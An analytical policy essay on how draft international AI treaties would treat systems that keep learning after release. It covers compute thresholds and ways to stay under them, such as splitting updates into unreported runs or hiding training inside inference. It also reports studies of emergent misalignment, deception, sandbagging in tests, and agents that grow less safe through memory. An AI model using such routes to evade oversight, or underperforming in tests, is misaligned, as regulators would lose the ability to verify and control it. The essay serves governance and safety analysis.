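The requirement to submit all training data is hard to meet for a system that learns in use. CodeBot will learn from conversations that have not happened yet, so its developer cannot submit them in advance. On a strict reading of the MIRI agreement, inspectors could never approve continual weight updates above 10²² FLOP. The draft treaty's *Article IV* is easier to apply because inspectors could examine the data as they arrived. Under either draft, inspectors would see users' conversations. Scher and colleagues propose supervising and logging access to such data, but inspection would still raise the privacy problem that limits on computing power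 might seem to avoid.

### Which kinds of learning count

The MIRI agreement defines a training run the same way as Article II of *If Anyone Builds It*, so weight updates made while a system is in use count under both drafts. Training an adapter counts too, so a developer could not avoid the limit by leaving the main network unchanged.

Context learning and stored memory use none of the allowance, however much the system writes. An assistant could use 10²⁵ FLOP over a year to solve problems and write skill files about them, and its training total would still be zero. Some of this computation might count if the developer later trained the weights on those files.

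Article I of the MIRI agreement forbids developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", which would include a system that became superintelligent through its notes. But an inspector could not use FLOP counts to prove that this had happened, and would need a test of ability, which the limit on computing power was supposed to replace.

### How small updates add up

Imagine that a company keeps CodeBot on 16 H100s, the most it can have without inspection, and uses them day and night to update CodeBot's weights. Both drafts rate an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.584 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, the time needed to reach each limit is:

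- 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²³ FLOP: 73 days
- 10²⁴ FLOP: two years

Chips rarely reach their peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a faster, less precise number format, which gives the same 7.3 days.

In one day, the 16 chips perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. If each day's update counts as a separate training run, the company never has to report any of them. Even a weekly update would use only 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the reporting threshold. After a year, CodeBot would have had 5 × 10²³ FLOP of further training, five times the limit for a single post-training run.

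A large data centre could do this much faster. At their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²³ operations in under three hours. If a model there updated its weights every minute, each update would use about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a day's updates would total more than eight times the post-training limit. Inspectors would be on site, but if each update counted as a separate run, they would find no run that exceeded the limit.

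Appendix A of the MIRI report, which contains the agreement's full text, has no clause that adds successive training runs together. Nor do the draft treaty's articles on definitions and training. The definition of a training run offers some support for adding them, because it covers any "process" that optimises parameters and gives repeated self-play as an example. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself for many rounds, and all the rounds evidently count as one run. An official could reasonably also count all the training of a product that never stops learning as one run.

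The MIRI agreement also restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" its thresholds. This restriction might cover a developer who split a large run into pieces to avoid reporting it, but probably not a company that updated its product daily because customers wanted it to. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP counting is still technically ambiguous and needs more precise definitions.

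The choice of counting rule makes a large difference to the 16-chip CodeBot.

| What inspectors add together | When the company must first report | When weight updates must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each daily update is a separate run | Never | Never |
| All updates in the past 30 days | After about a week | Never |
| All updates since release | After about a week | After 73 days, at 10²³ FLOP |
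| The original training and all updates | Before the original training | After about 37 days, at 10²⁴ FLOP, if the original training used 9.5 × 10²³ |

Counting each update separately would make the limit almost meaningless for a system that learns continually. Adding up the updates over 30 days would bring in inspectors within a week, and under the MIRI agreement they could refuse permission. If they did not refuse, CodeBot could still receive five times the post-training limit every year.

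The strictest rule would also count the original training. It would forbid every weight update to the older models that have already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, although the paper's proposal allows some post-training of those models.

The post-training limit would best serve its purpose if it capped the total computing power used for learning since release. CodeBot would have a fixed allowance. Once the company had used all of it, CodeBot could keep running with its weights frozen.

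The total would have to follow the weights, because otherwise a developer could restart the count every few weeks by renaming the model. Inspectors would also need a rule for copies. Suppose 2,000 copies of an assistant each spend 10²⁰ FLOP a month learning from their own users. One copy uses 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, well below the reporting threshold. But if the developer merges all the copies' changes into a shared model each month, that model gains the results of 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training a month. A fair count would therefore include every operation that contributed to the weights now in use and exclude training by copies whose changes were never merged into them.

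Governments could add such a rule without renegotiating the whole agreement. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can change definitions and thresholds, although the United States or China could veto the change.

### Telling use from training

A limit on training requires inspectors to distinguish training from inference (running a trained model to get answers). The MIRI agreement and *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It list similar methods. Inspectors could visit data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would repeat some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results. If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

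One of the simpler checks is to limit the speed of network cables. Machines that train a model together usually have to exchange large amounts of data about how to change the weights, while machines that only answer questions can work more independently. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does, so inspectors could allow inference and prevent training by requiring slow cables. MIRI's list of recent work includes a July 2026 project on this method and an April article on detecting illicit training spread across many sites.

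A system that updates its weights in use does both inference and training. It answers a programmer's question, receives a correction and changes its weights, perhaps on the same chips within a few seconds. Slow cables between machines would not prevent an update small enough for one machine. A developer permitted to combine lessons from many machines also has a legitimate reason to want fast cables. Slow cables are therefore better for enforcing a complete freeze on learning than for enforcing a limited allowance.

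Power meters would not reliably show whether a service was training its model either. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to process a token (a word or part of a word) and about six to train on one. If a service trained on 1% of the tokens it handled, its total computing would rise by only about 3%, which an inspector could mistake for an ordinary increase in use. For a service that used 10²⁴ FLOP a day on inference, the unreported training would use about 3 × 10²² FLOP a day and pass the post-training limit on the fourth day.

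Repeating the declared work should be more effective. If an operator claims to run a frozen model, inspectors can run the approved weights on the same questions with the same random numbers and compare the answers. A clear difference would suggest that the weights had changed. But if the model is allowed to learn, inspectors need the exact weights it had when it answered and every update up to that point. The operator would have to keep a very detailed record, including private conversations.

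It is also unclear where training begins when a system learns from its own answers. Suppose an assistant makes 100 equally long attempts at each problem, and its developer trains it on the best one. By the same rule of thumb, the final training step uses about 3% of the total computing power. Reinforcement learning in a laboratory often works similarly, and the drafts' definition of a training run includes it. But if the assistant made those attempts for a paying customer, the operator could call them ordinary inference and declare only the training step. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* draws a similar distinction between inference for outside users and inference that is part of a laboratory's training programme.

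*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examined whether developers could repeat this cycle, using a model's best answers to train a better model of similar size. It found no direct evidence that they were doing so, but the conditions for it were in place. Developers were making models smaller relative to the amount of training they received, which makes answers cheaper to produce. The cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks was also falling by a median factor of 73 a year. If developers can produce good training examples this cheaply, the rules should count the computing used to produce them as well as the computing used in the training step.

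The most practical solution would be to answer users' questions on one group of chips and update the weights on another, under closer inspection. Inspectors could then count the training operations and check each new set of weights before it moved to the first group. Users would wait longer for improvements, and the result would be much like releasing frequent new versions under a freeze rule. Scher and colleagues' rule on switching off unverifiable chips would give operators a strong reason to accept the delay.

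### Controls on inference

Limits on training might not always be enough. In the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues write that governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures, if someone had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference or do much of the work of AI development. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking the system to do, as well as how much computing it used.

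This is a serious problem for a system that learns through notes, because its chips are doing inference. Every check described above would correctly identify the work as inference and miss the learning. To stop an assistant from writing better skill files for itself, inspectors would have to examine the files or limit how long the assistant can run and what it can save.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through inference alone. Negotiators would have to reassess this for the models in use when an agreement began. In its discussion of the thresholds, MIRI already considered it plausible that AI systems would do advanced AI research on their own within a couple of years.

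### More efficient learning and the limit on research

A fixed FLOP limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, the smallest amount of hardware that inspectors have to watch for shrinks just as quickly.

| Years of progress | Hardware that can do what 16 H100s could do at the start |
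|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 0.6 of an H100 |

If a consumer PC has between a third and a tenth of an H100's capacity, it would match the original 16-chip cluster after three and a half to five years. Progress may be much faster. A December 2025 article from MIRI suggests a factor of 60 a year for "catch-up" progress, meaning reductions in the computing power needed to reach an ability that some model already has. At that rate, a PC would need only about a year.

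Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden improvements than steady ones, because regulators might have little warning. They specifically mention inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, and a good method of continual learning could be one. If CodeBot could learn as much from 10²¹ FLOP as today's models learn from 10²³, it could make a large gain in an update that nobody had to report. Counting FLOP better would help only until such learning methods became common.

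The MIRI agreement would restrict the research that would produce these methods. An international research division would classify risky work as either "controlled", which researchers could continue under monitoring, or "banned", which governments would have to prevent. The agreement would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on spreading training across places that inspectors do not monitor. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if the work did not advance general abilities.

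The two drafts differ in how much research on continual learning they would cover. *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would increase their abilities or make AI more efficient to develop or use. A better way to update weights would almost certainly be restricted. The MIRI agreement restricts improvements in training only if they would "significantly" increase abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing it requires. A modest improvement might therefore be legal, and several could add up to a large one.

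It is less clear whether limits on research would cover work on memory. The draft treaty does not count prompting and similar techniques among the methods for creating frontier models, so someone could argue that its research limits do not apply to better notes and skill files. The MIRI agreement names training methods in its list of restricted research, but the list is not presented as complete. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban should also cover advances in inference algorithms. Negotiators could resolve the doubt by naming memory methods in the text.

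Governments could enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in certain organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape attention. Memory research may be particularly easy to hide, because a small team can use an existing model to test new ways of taking notes, without training anything.

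Restricting research also doesn't stop people from using methods that are already public. Anyone with a capable model can give it a library of skill files like Voyager's, and the model can keep adding to it without further research. A sufficiently capable assistant might even find a better way to organise its own notes, and interviews with human researchers would not reveal that it had. MIRI warns that research limits would become harder to verify if many people had AI systems that could do AI research.

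Scher and colleagues still provide for some testing. Article XIII of their agreement lets the technical body test models from declared training runs and use the results to adjust the thresholds. They also want it to track new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. The technical body could do the same for memory by testing older models with large collections of skill files. If the scores rose sharply, it could lower the limits on training, but the models that produced those scores would already be in use.

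## How much a released system can gain by learning

Supporters of the five views expect different amounts of learning after release. If a system gains little and soon stops improving, a regulator can test it once and leave a margin for those gains. If its gains are large and keep growing, they will exceed even a generous margin, and the regulator will need a freeze, a low ceiling or frequent tests.

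### Two expectations

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), expects AI systems to learn a great deal after release. He explained why in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview on 25 November 2025, which has a chapter titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment". According to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*, he thinks of superintelligence as a system that can learn any job, and does not expect it to know every job at release. Different instances would learn different skills. Davies's *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* quotes him comparing such a system to a "super intelligent 15 year old".

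People develop much of their expertise after leaving school. A future surgeon and a future lawyer may leave school with similar knowledge, and an exam at 15 would predict little about what either could do at 40. If AI systems develop like this, a test of their abilities at release would predict little about what they could later learn to do.

This would also complicate any definition that requires a system to exceed humans at essentially all tasks. Suppose a developer releases 100 copies of such a learner, and each spends a year in a different field. Each copy gets far ahead of the experts in its own field and perhaps a few others, so none is superintelligent alone. If the developer can merge what the copies have learned into one model, that model could far exceed the experts in all 100 fields as soon as it exists.

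Davies objects that Sutskever does not describe the engineering behind this "learning". Outsiders can't supply the details, because SSI has revealed little about itself beyond having raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). For now, Sutskever's account is a research goal, and a regulator can't use it to estimate how fast a system will improve.

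Learning in use may instead amount to "something like better memory or a longer context window", a possibility Wilf-Townsend raises without endorsing. The best argument for this view is that people mostly teach an assistant about themselves and their work, such as that a guest has a nut allergy or that a team uses version 4 of a library. These facts make the assistant more useful to one customer but don't improve its skill in fields such as chemistry.

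One person also supplies very little training material. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and a heavy user exchanges 10 million tokens with it in a year. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so training on this text once would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about six millionths of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the two draft agreements would ban a training run.

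But if a developer pooled the conversations of a million such users, the same calculation would give 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small-data argument therefore holds for separate copies that each learn from one person, but not for a central model that learns from everyone.

### What today's products learn

Most products that learn from their users do so by saving text. But Cursor updates the model itself for Tab, which suggests changes to code. It does this several times a day in response to how people use Tab, although each update is technically a new version.

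Meta released the model Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 with a feature it calls "active memory". According to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, Meta says the feature lets the model carry important information across conversations and bring back whatever is relevant to the current task. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying the model can carry information across "days, weeks, months". Neither article mentions changes to the model's weights, and the descriptions fit stored memory.

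| Product or feature | What it carries forward | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab | Lessons from users' behaviour | Yes, when Cursor issues an update |
| Memory in chat assistants | Notes about the user | No |
| Skill files in assistants | Instructions for a kind of task | No |
| Claude's summaries of long sessions | A shorter account of earlier work | No |
| Muse Wonder's "active memory" | Details from earlier conversations | Unclear, but probably not |

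Meta also calls Muse Wonder a major leap toward "personal superintelligence", its phrase for an assistant that helps with someone's own life and work. A system could do that very well and still be far from exceeding humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

As of December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use, according to Wilf-Townsend. Regulators therefore need evidence about memory first, because customers already have systems with memory. Evidence about weight updates will matter more if developers start to sell models that update their own weights.

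### Gains from notes and skill files

A note can save a system work without making it more capable. If CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, spends three hours finding out why a program crashes and writes down the cause, it can fix the same crash next month in minutes. It could have solved the problem without the note, but more slowly.

On a long project, though, saving time can let a system do work it otherwise couldn't. It may never finish a 200-step job if it has to rediscover every method, but with a library of working programs it can build each new program from earlier ones. Notes can also contain facts that weren't in the model's training data.

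A system with fixed weights can also do better by using more computing power when it answers, and Ruiloba Portilla studied how far this can replace training. On a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train another needed about 14 times as many tokens to match its score (1.6 million compared with 111,300), though the general figure in the analysis is closer to 25 times. In every period examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens.

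Those results suggest that a system can't gain unlimited ability just by thinking with the same weights, but they don't establish a limit on what it could gain from memory. The tested models could use only what they had worked out for the current question, whereas a system with a skill library can start from months of earlier work.

Experiments on memory can easily overstate the gain. In *Learning on the Job*, for example, an agent that does better on its fourth attempt at a banking task may simply remember what worked on the third. To measure a gain in ability, researchers would need to give the agent new tasks and compare it with an identical agent with its memory switched off.

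### SEAL, a model that writes its own training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested SEAL, a method in which a model changes its weights by training on text it has written itself. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. A training program then uses the passage and the list to update a small set of added weights. After this update, the researchers ask the model questions about the passage without showing it.

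SEAL also trains the model to write better notes. The model writes several sets of notes for each passage, and the researchers train a separate copy of the model on each set and test it. They then train the model to write notes like those that led to the best score. They did this twice, with 50 passages each time, using a model with seven billion weights.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
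|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after it learned to write better ones | 47.0% |

When the model learned from 200 passages together, it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. These gains are substantial, but the researchers had chosen passages that the model could already understand when given the text. Learning increased how much it could recall without the text, which supports the expectation that learning in use will resemble better memory.

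A second experiment used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The model chose how to train itself on each puzzle, including how fast to learn and how to vary the examples. A small model with one billion weights solved none of the eight test puzzles without this training. When it trained with settings of its own choice, 20% of its attempts succeeded before it had practiced choosing settings, and 72.5% (29 out of 40) succeeded afterward.

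The rise from 20% to 72.5% is important because the model became better at learning. But the researchers tested it on eight puzzles selected because the same model could solve them all with the best settings known to human experts. The model learned to find settings almost as good as the ones people had already found, and the experiment doesn't show that it could find better ones.

Zweiger and colleagues also updated the model on one passage after another, and its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. A system that keeps losing old knowledge would struggle to exceed humans at essentially all tasks, however quickly it learned new ones. The researchers made no special effort to prevent forgetting, so later methods may do better.

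In SEAL, people write the instructions that tell the model what kind of notes to produce. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) had the model write those instructions itself. The model did better when it could consult an archive of its earlier attempts, which is a simple form of stored memory. Even then, its instructions worked only nearly as well as the best ones written by people.

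In principle, a system could also improve itself by rewriting the software around it. In both studies, the model could choose only its training material and settings, and people designed the rest of the process. The results may therefore underestimate how much a system with more freedom could gain.

### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint by Fan, He and colleagues, describes a model that changed its weights without any training. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, a public model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace where it could write code.

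The model wrote programs that changed some of the numbers, then compared its answers with and without the change. It could run itself up to 20 times in a session. In the main experiment, the researchers' software tested the final change on practice problems the model couldn't see, and the model could then submit or withdraw it.

The researchers reported eight sessions of this kind. The model withdrew in five and submitted three edits, which the researchers tested on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each.

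| Weights | Correct answers | Answers that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% |
| Edited in session 1 | 57.8% | Not reported |
| Edited in session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% |
| Edited in session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% |

The gain in session 1 was small enough to be chance, but the gains in the other two sessions were clearly larger than chance would explain. The best edit simply raised a single setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of one type. The model's explanation was that this would make its long reasoning less likely to get stuck.

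Fan and colleagues also tried three smaller models from the same family, with two, four and nine billion weights. The smallest made no edit, and the other two made edits that damaged their own performance, with the nine-billion model falling from 47.5% to zero. The researchers conclude that the ability emerges in larger models, but this is weak evidence for a trend because each smaller model had only one complete session with its own weights.

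No independent team appears to have repeated the work. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, found no replication as of 26 November and noted that the preprint had not passed peer review.

The sessions also differed from ordinary use because the researchers asked the model to improve itself and supplied thousands of practice problems with known answers. A customer's assistant would often have no reliable way to tell whether an edit had helped.

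If the method works outside the laboratory, a limit on computing power would do little to stop it. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one chip. Even an H100 running at its rated speed for three hours performs about 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the amount developers would have to report under either draft agreement.

### Recovered ability and new ability

A system can improve by learning to do something new, or by no longer making a mistake that hid what it could already do. Fan and colleagues' results look much more like the second kind of improvement.

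The original model often got stuck. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. The researchers counted such answers as wrong, though in some similar cases the model had found the right result early and then failed to stop.

The gain seems to come from finishing more answers, since the edited models' finished answers were no more likely to be right. The original model finished 66.4% of its answers and got 57.2% right overall, so about 86% of its finished answers were correct. After session 8, it finished 73.9% and got 63.8% right overall, so the share was still about 86%, as it was after session 2.

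If the model finished every answer and kept the same success rate, it would score about 86%, and further edits of this type could not raise the score beyond that. This calculation does not prove that the model learned nothing new, because the additional answers it finished may have been to harder problems. But the experiment offers little evidence of new mathematical ability.

An earlier experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fits the same explanation. According to The Rio Times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small model and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. That model often repeated itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely did so.

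Fan and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to test recovery. They overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with random numbers, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model found and repaired the fault, which raised the copy's score to 33%, against 58.5% for the original. The repair also restored most of the copy's ability to answer questions about images, although the model had used only text problems to find it. A single edit can therefore restore many abilities, and a regulator who saw only the scores before and after might mistake this for very fast learning.

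A ban on superintelligence should treat recovered and new abilities alike once a system is in use, since customers can use both. The difference matters for the test before release. Thorough elicitation should already bring out most of what the system could later recover, but it can't find abilities that the system will acquire only from future experience, so the margin for learning has to cover those.

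### When gains build on each other

Even a large gain is manageable if it happens once. For example, an assistant might improve by ten fields when it first gets a memory and then stay at that level. The regulator could measure that gain by testing the assistant with a well-filled memory. A gain that makes further gains easier is more dangerous, because the total could become very large after many small steps.

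Fan and colleagues' claim that their model "keeps getting better" over eight sessions is misleading. Every session started from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Each submitted edit replaced the one before it, and the accuracy of the version in use rose only because the best edit happened to come last. If session 8 had come first, the next edit would have made the version in use worse. Three unrelated edits in random order would run from worst to best one time in six.

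The researchers suggest letting the edited model run the next session on itself, which would be a far more informative experiment. The gains should shrink with each round if the model's edits mainly fix repetition, but they might hold steady or grow if a better model also finds better edits.

SEAL comes closer to a compounding gain, because practice made the model better at producing useful training material. But when the researchers had the model practice on passages for more than two rounds, the extra rounds added less and less. Compounding also requires the system to keep its earlier gains, and SEAL's model gradually lost some of what it had learned.

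I think the available experiments suggest modest gains for the systems they tested, but they are a poor guide to the most capable systems. The models had between one billion and 27 billion weights, and the learning lasted for hours or for a limited series of updates. Fan and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at improving themselves, though they did not test a larger one. If they are right, a leading model could gain far more than 6.6 points.

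### Measuring ability over a long period

To settle the question, researchers would need to track how a system's ability changes with experience for long enough to see whether it levels off. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that existing tests of learning through context or memory cover only particular domains. Many environments for testing continual learning in other AI systems measure overall performance but don't track how a system's full set of abilities develops.

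Short trials can't show how much a released system can gain by learning, because very different learning curves may start out almost the same. In the earlier invented case, the legal limit is 95 fields and the assistant starts at 60. One version of the assistant might slowly level off at 75 fields, while another might improve by 2% a month.

| Months of use | Fields, if learning levels off at 75 | Fields, if learning compounds at 2% a month |
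|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| 12 | 69.5 | 76.1 |
| 24 | 73.0 | 96.5 |

The first column follows the formula 75 − 15e^(−t/12), where t is the number of months, and the second follows 60 × 1.02ᵗ. If the test is accurate only to within three fields, a regulator could not reliably tell the two versions apart at six months. At two years, the first is still well within the legal limit, while the second is superintelligent.

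Researchers could draw such a curve in about a month if they gave the system two years of experience in a sandbox that ran a day's work every hour. They should measure experience by the number and type of tasks, since two systems can have very different workloads in the same period.

Researchers could start the experiment with identical copies of the system and let some learn while the others did the same work with learning switched off. This would show how much of any improvement came from learning rather than from better tools or more time. They should also compare the learners with a copy of the original system that skilled testers had tried to get the most out of. Any advantage over that copy would be better evidence of new ability.

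At regular intervals, everyone would take new tests in all 100 fields, including those the learners had not practiced. Researchers could then erase the notes from some copies and restore the original weights in others to see which kind of learning produced the gains. They would also need to run some copies together and try merging what different copies had learned, or they could miss the route to superintelligence that Sutskever's account suggests.

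Finding the ceiling would take time, because a curve that has been flat for a week may rise again when the system acquires a skill that makes other skills easier to learn. A useful check is how much the system gains each time its total experience doubles. In the levelling example, it gains 3.5 fields between months 12 and 24, and only 1.8 more by month 48. If each doubling adds less than the last, and the projected total stays well below 95, a single test with a margin becomes much easier to defend.

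The result would apply only to the learning method and range of experience the researchers tested. A developer who gave the same model a better memory, or began merging lessons from all its users, would need to measure the curve again.

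## Whether safe behaviour survives further learning

Further learning could change how a system behaves and make its certificate misleading, even if its ability levels off far below superintelligence. A regulator may have approved the system partly because it refuses to help with attacks, answers testers honestly and stays within the limits of its change plan.

If a ban limits only ability, a system that stops being honest or obedient is a more serious problem than one that stops refusing harmful requests. A system that has learned to underperform in tests may exceed the limit without anyone noticing, and one that ignores its plan may keep acquiring skills the regulator never approved. Most experiments so far measure refusals and harmful answers, so they offer only indirect evidence about honesty and obedience.

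### How learning can change behaviour

A training program updates a model's weights by calculating how to change each one so that the model does better on new examples. If those examples contain no dangerous requests, the calculation doesn't measure whether the model still refuses them. An update that improves a skill can therefore overwrite refusals stored in the same weights. Barez points out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that a network prone to forgetting old skills could forget its safety training in the same way.

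A system with stored memory instead searches its records for similar past tasks when a new task arrives, and adds them to the text that the model reads. Suppose a customer service agent once gave an undeserved refund and received a top rating. The next time somebody complains, the agent finds that record and becomes more likely to offer a refund.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) credit Qi and colleagues, among others, with showing that a small amount of training can do this, even on harmless examples and even when developers train only an adapter.

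In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extend an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious, compared with none from the original model. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

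The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, say for teaching. The researchers infer that the model responds to what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. That is mildly reassuring about CodeBot, because conversations with security researchers who explain why they want to discuss an exploit are less damaging to train on than examples of covert sabotage.

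The misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a retest that checked only refusals could have missed the change. The effect was also stronger when a question was formatted like the training material. A system that had learned from programming work might therefore answer general questions acceptably but misbehave when asked to reply in code.

Models differ greatly in how easily fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight public models on 13 sets of examples known to cause it, then tested them for eight kinds of such behaviour. They score each change by dividing the increase in misbehaviour by the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, its score is (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 0.5.

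| Model | Average change | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Larger models were not clearly more or less susceptible. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the adapter reached fewer parts of its unusual network. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some scores might differ in another run.

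An average score can hide a change in a single behaviour. Gemma-4-31B looks nearly unaffected overall, but its deception score rose sharply. The eight questions that Betley and colleagues used can also miss such changes. When Domingues and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A regulator who cares about honesty would need to test it separately.

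Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the effect is as robust as earlier studies suggest. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Superficial features of the training data can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

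### Training without bad examples

Developers would not normally train a released system on thousands of sabotaged answers. Models that generate their own training material are a closer parallel to learning in use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of such models before and after this training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. Every model tested became less safe, although the self-generated material contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers also tested two of the models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually.

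Some of these models had never been through the usual post-training, so they had relatively little safety training to lose. But the decline also appeared in AgentGen, which started from a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions. SEAgent learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had failed. It had refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

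### The goblins in ChatGPT

A harmless habit spread through ChatGPT in much the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often.

The source of ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI trained it by rewarding playful answers, and the reward happened to favour answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

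OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on. Yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the personality was off. Some of the model's own answers then became training examples for later models, which made the habit stronger. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. The company therefore added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding product.

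OpenAI trained these models as new versions, so this is not a case of continual learning, and nobody's safety was at stake. But it shows that a trait can spread beyond the setting in which a developer rewards it, and that a company with full access to its models can take months to find out why. A slightly greater willingness to tell users what they want to hear would have been much harder to spot than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

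### Memories of harmless work

The evidence on memory applies more directly to today's products, because customers already use this kind of learning. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of harmless tasks and then asked them to do harmful ones. All seven models they tested became more likely to comply, in both web browsing and simulated household work.

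A longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the memories with equally long general instructions. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

| Model | No memory | With memory of harmless tasks | Equally long prompt, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
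| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Because of the control, this is some of the most convincing evidence that ordinary experience can weaken safe behaviour. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the memories, which is almost entirely advice on how to get things done. An agent that reads three accounts of finished tasks is more inclined to finish the next one. Giving the agent more memories at once made it even less safe. In the household tests, compliance rose early and stayed high, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining.

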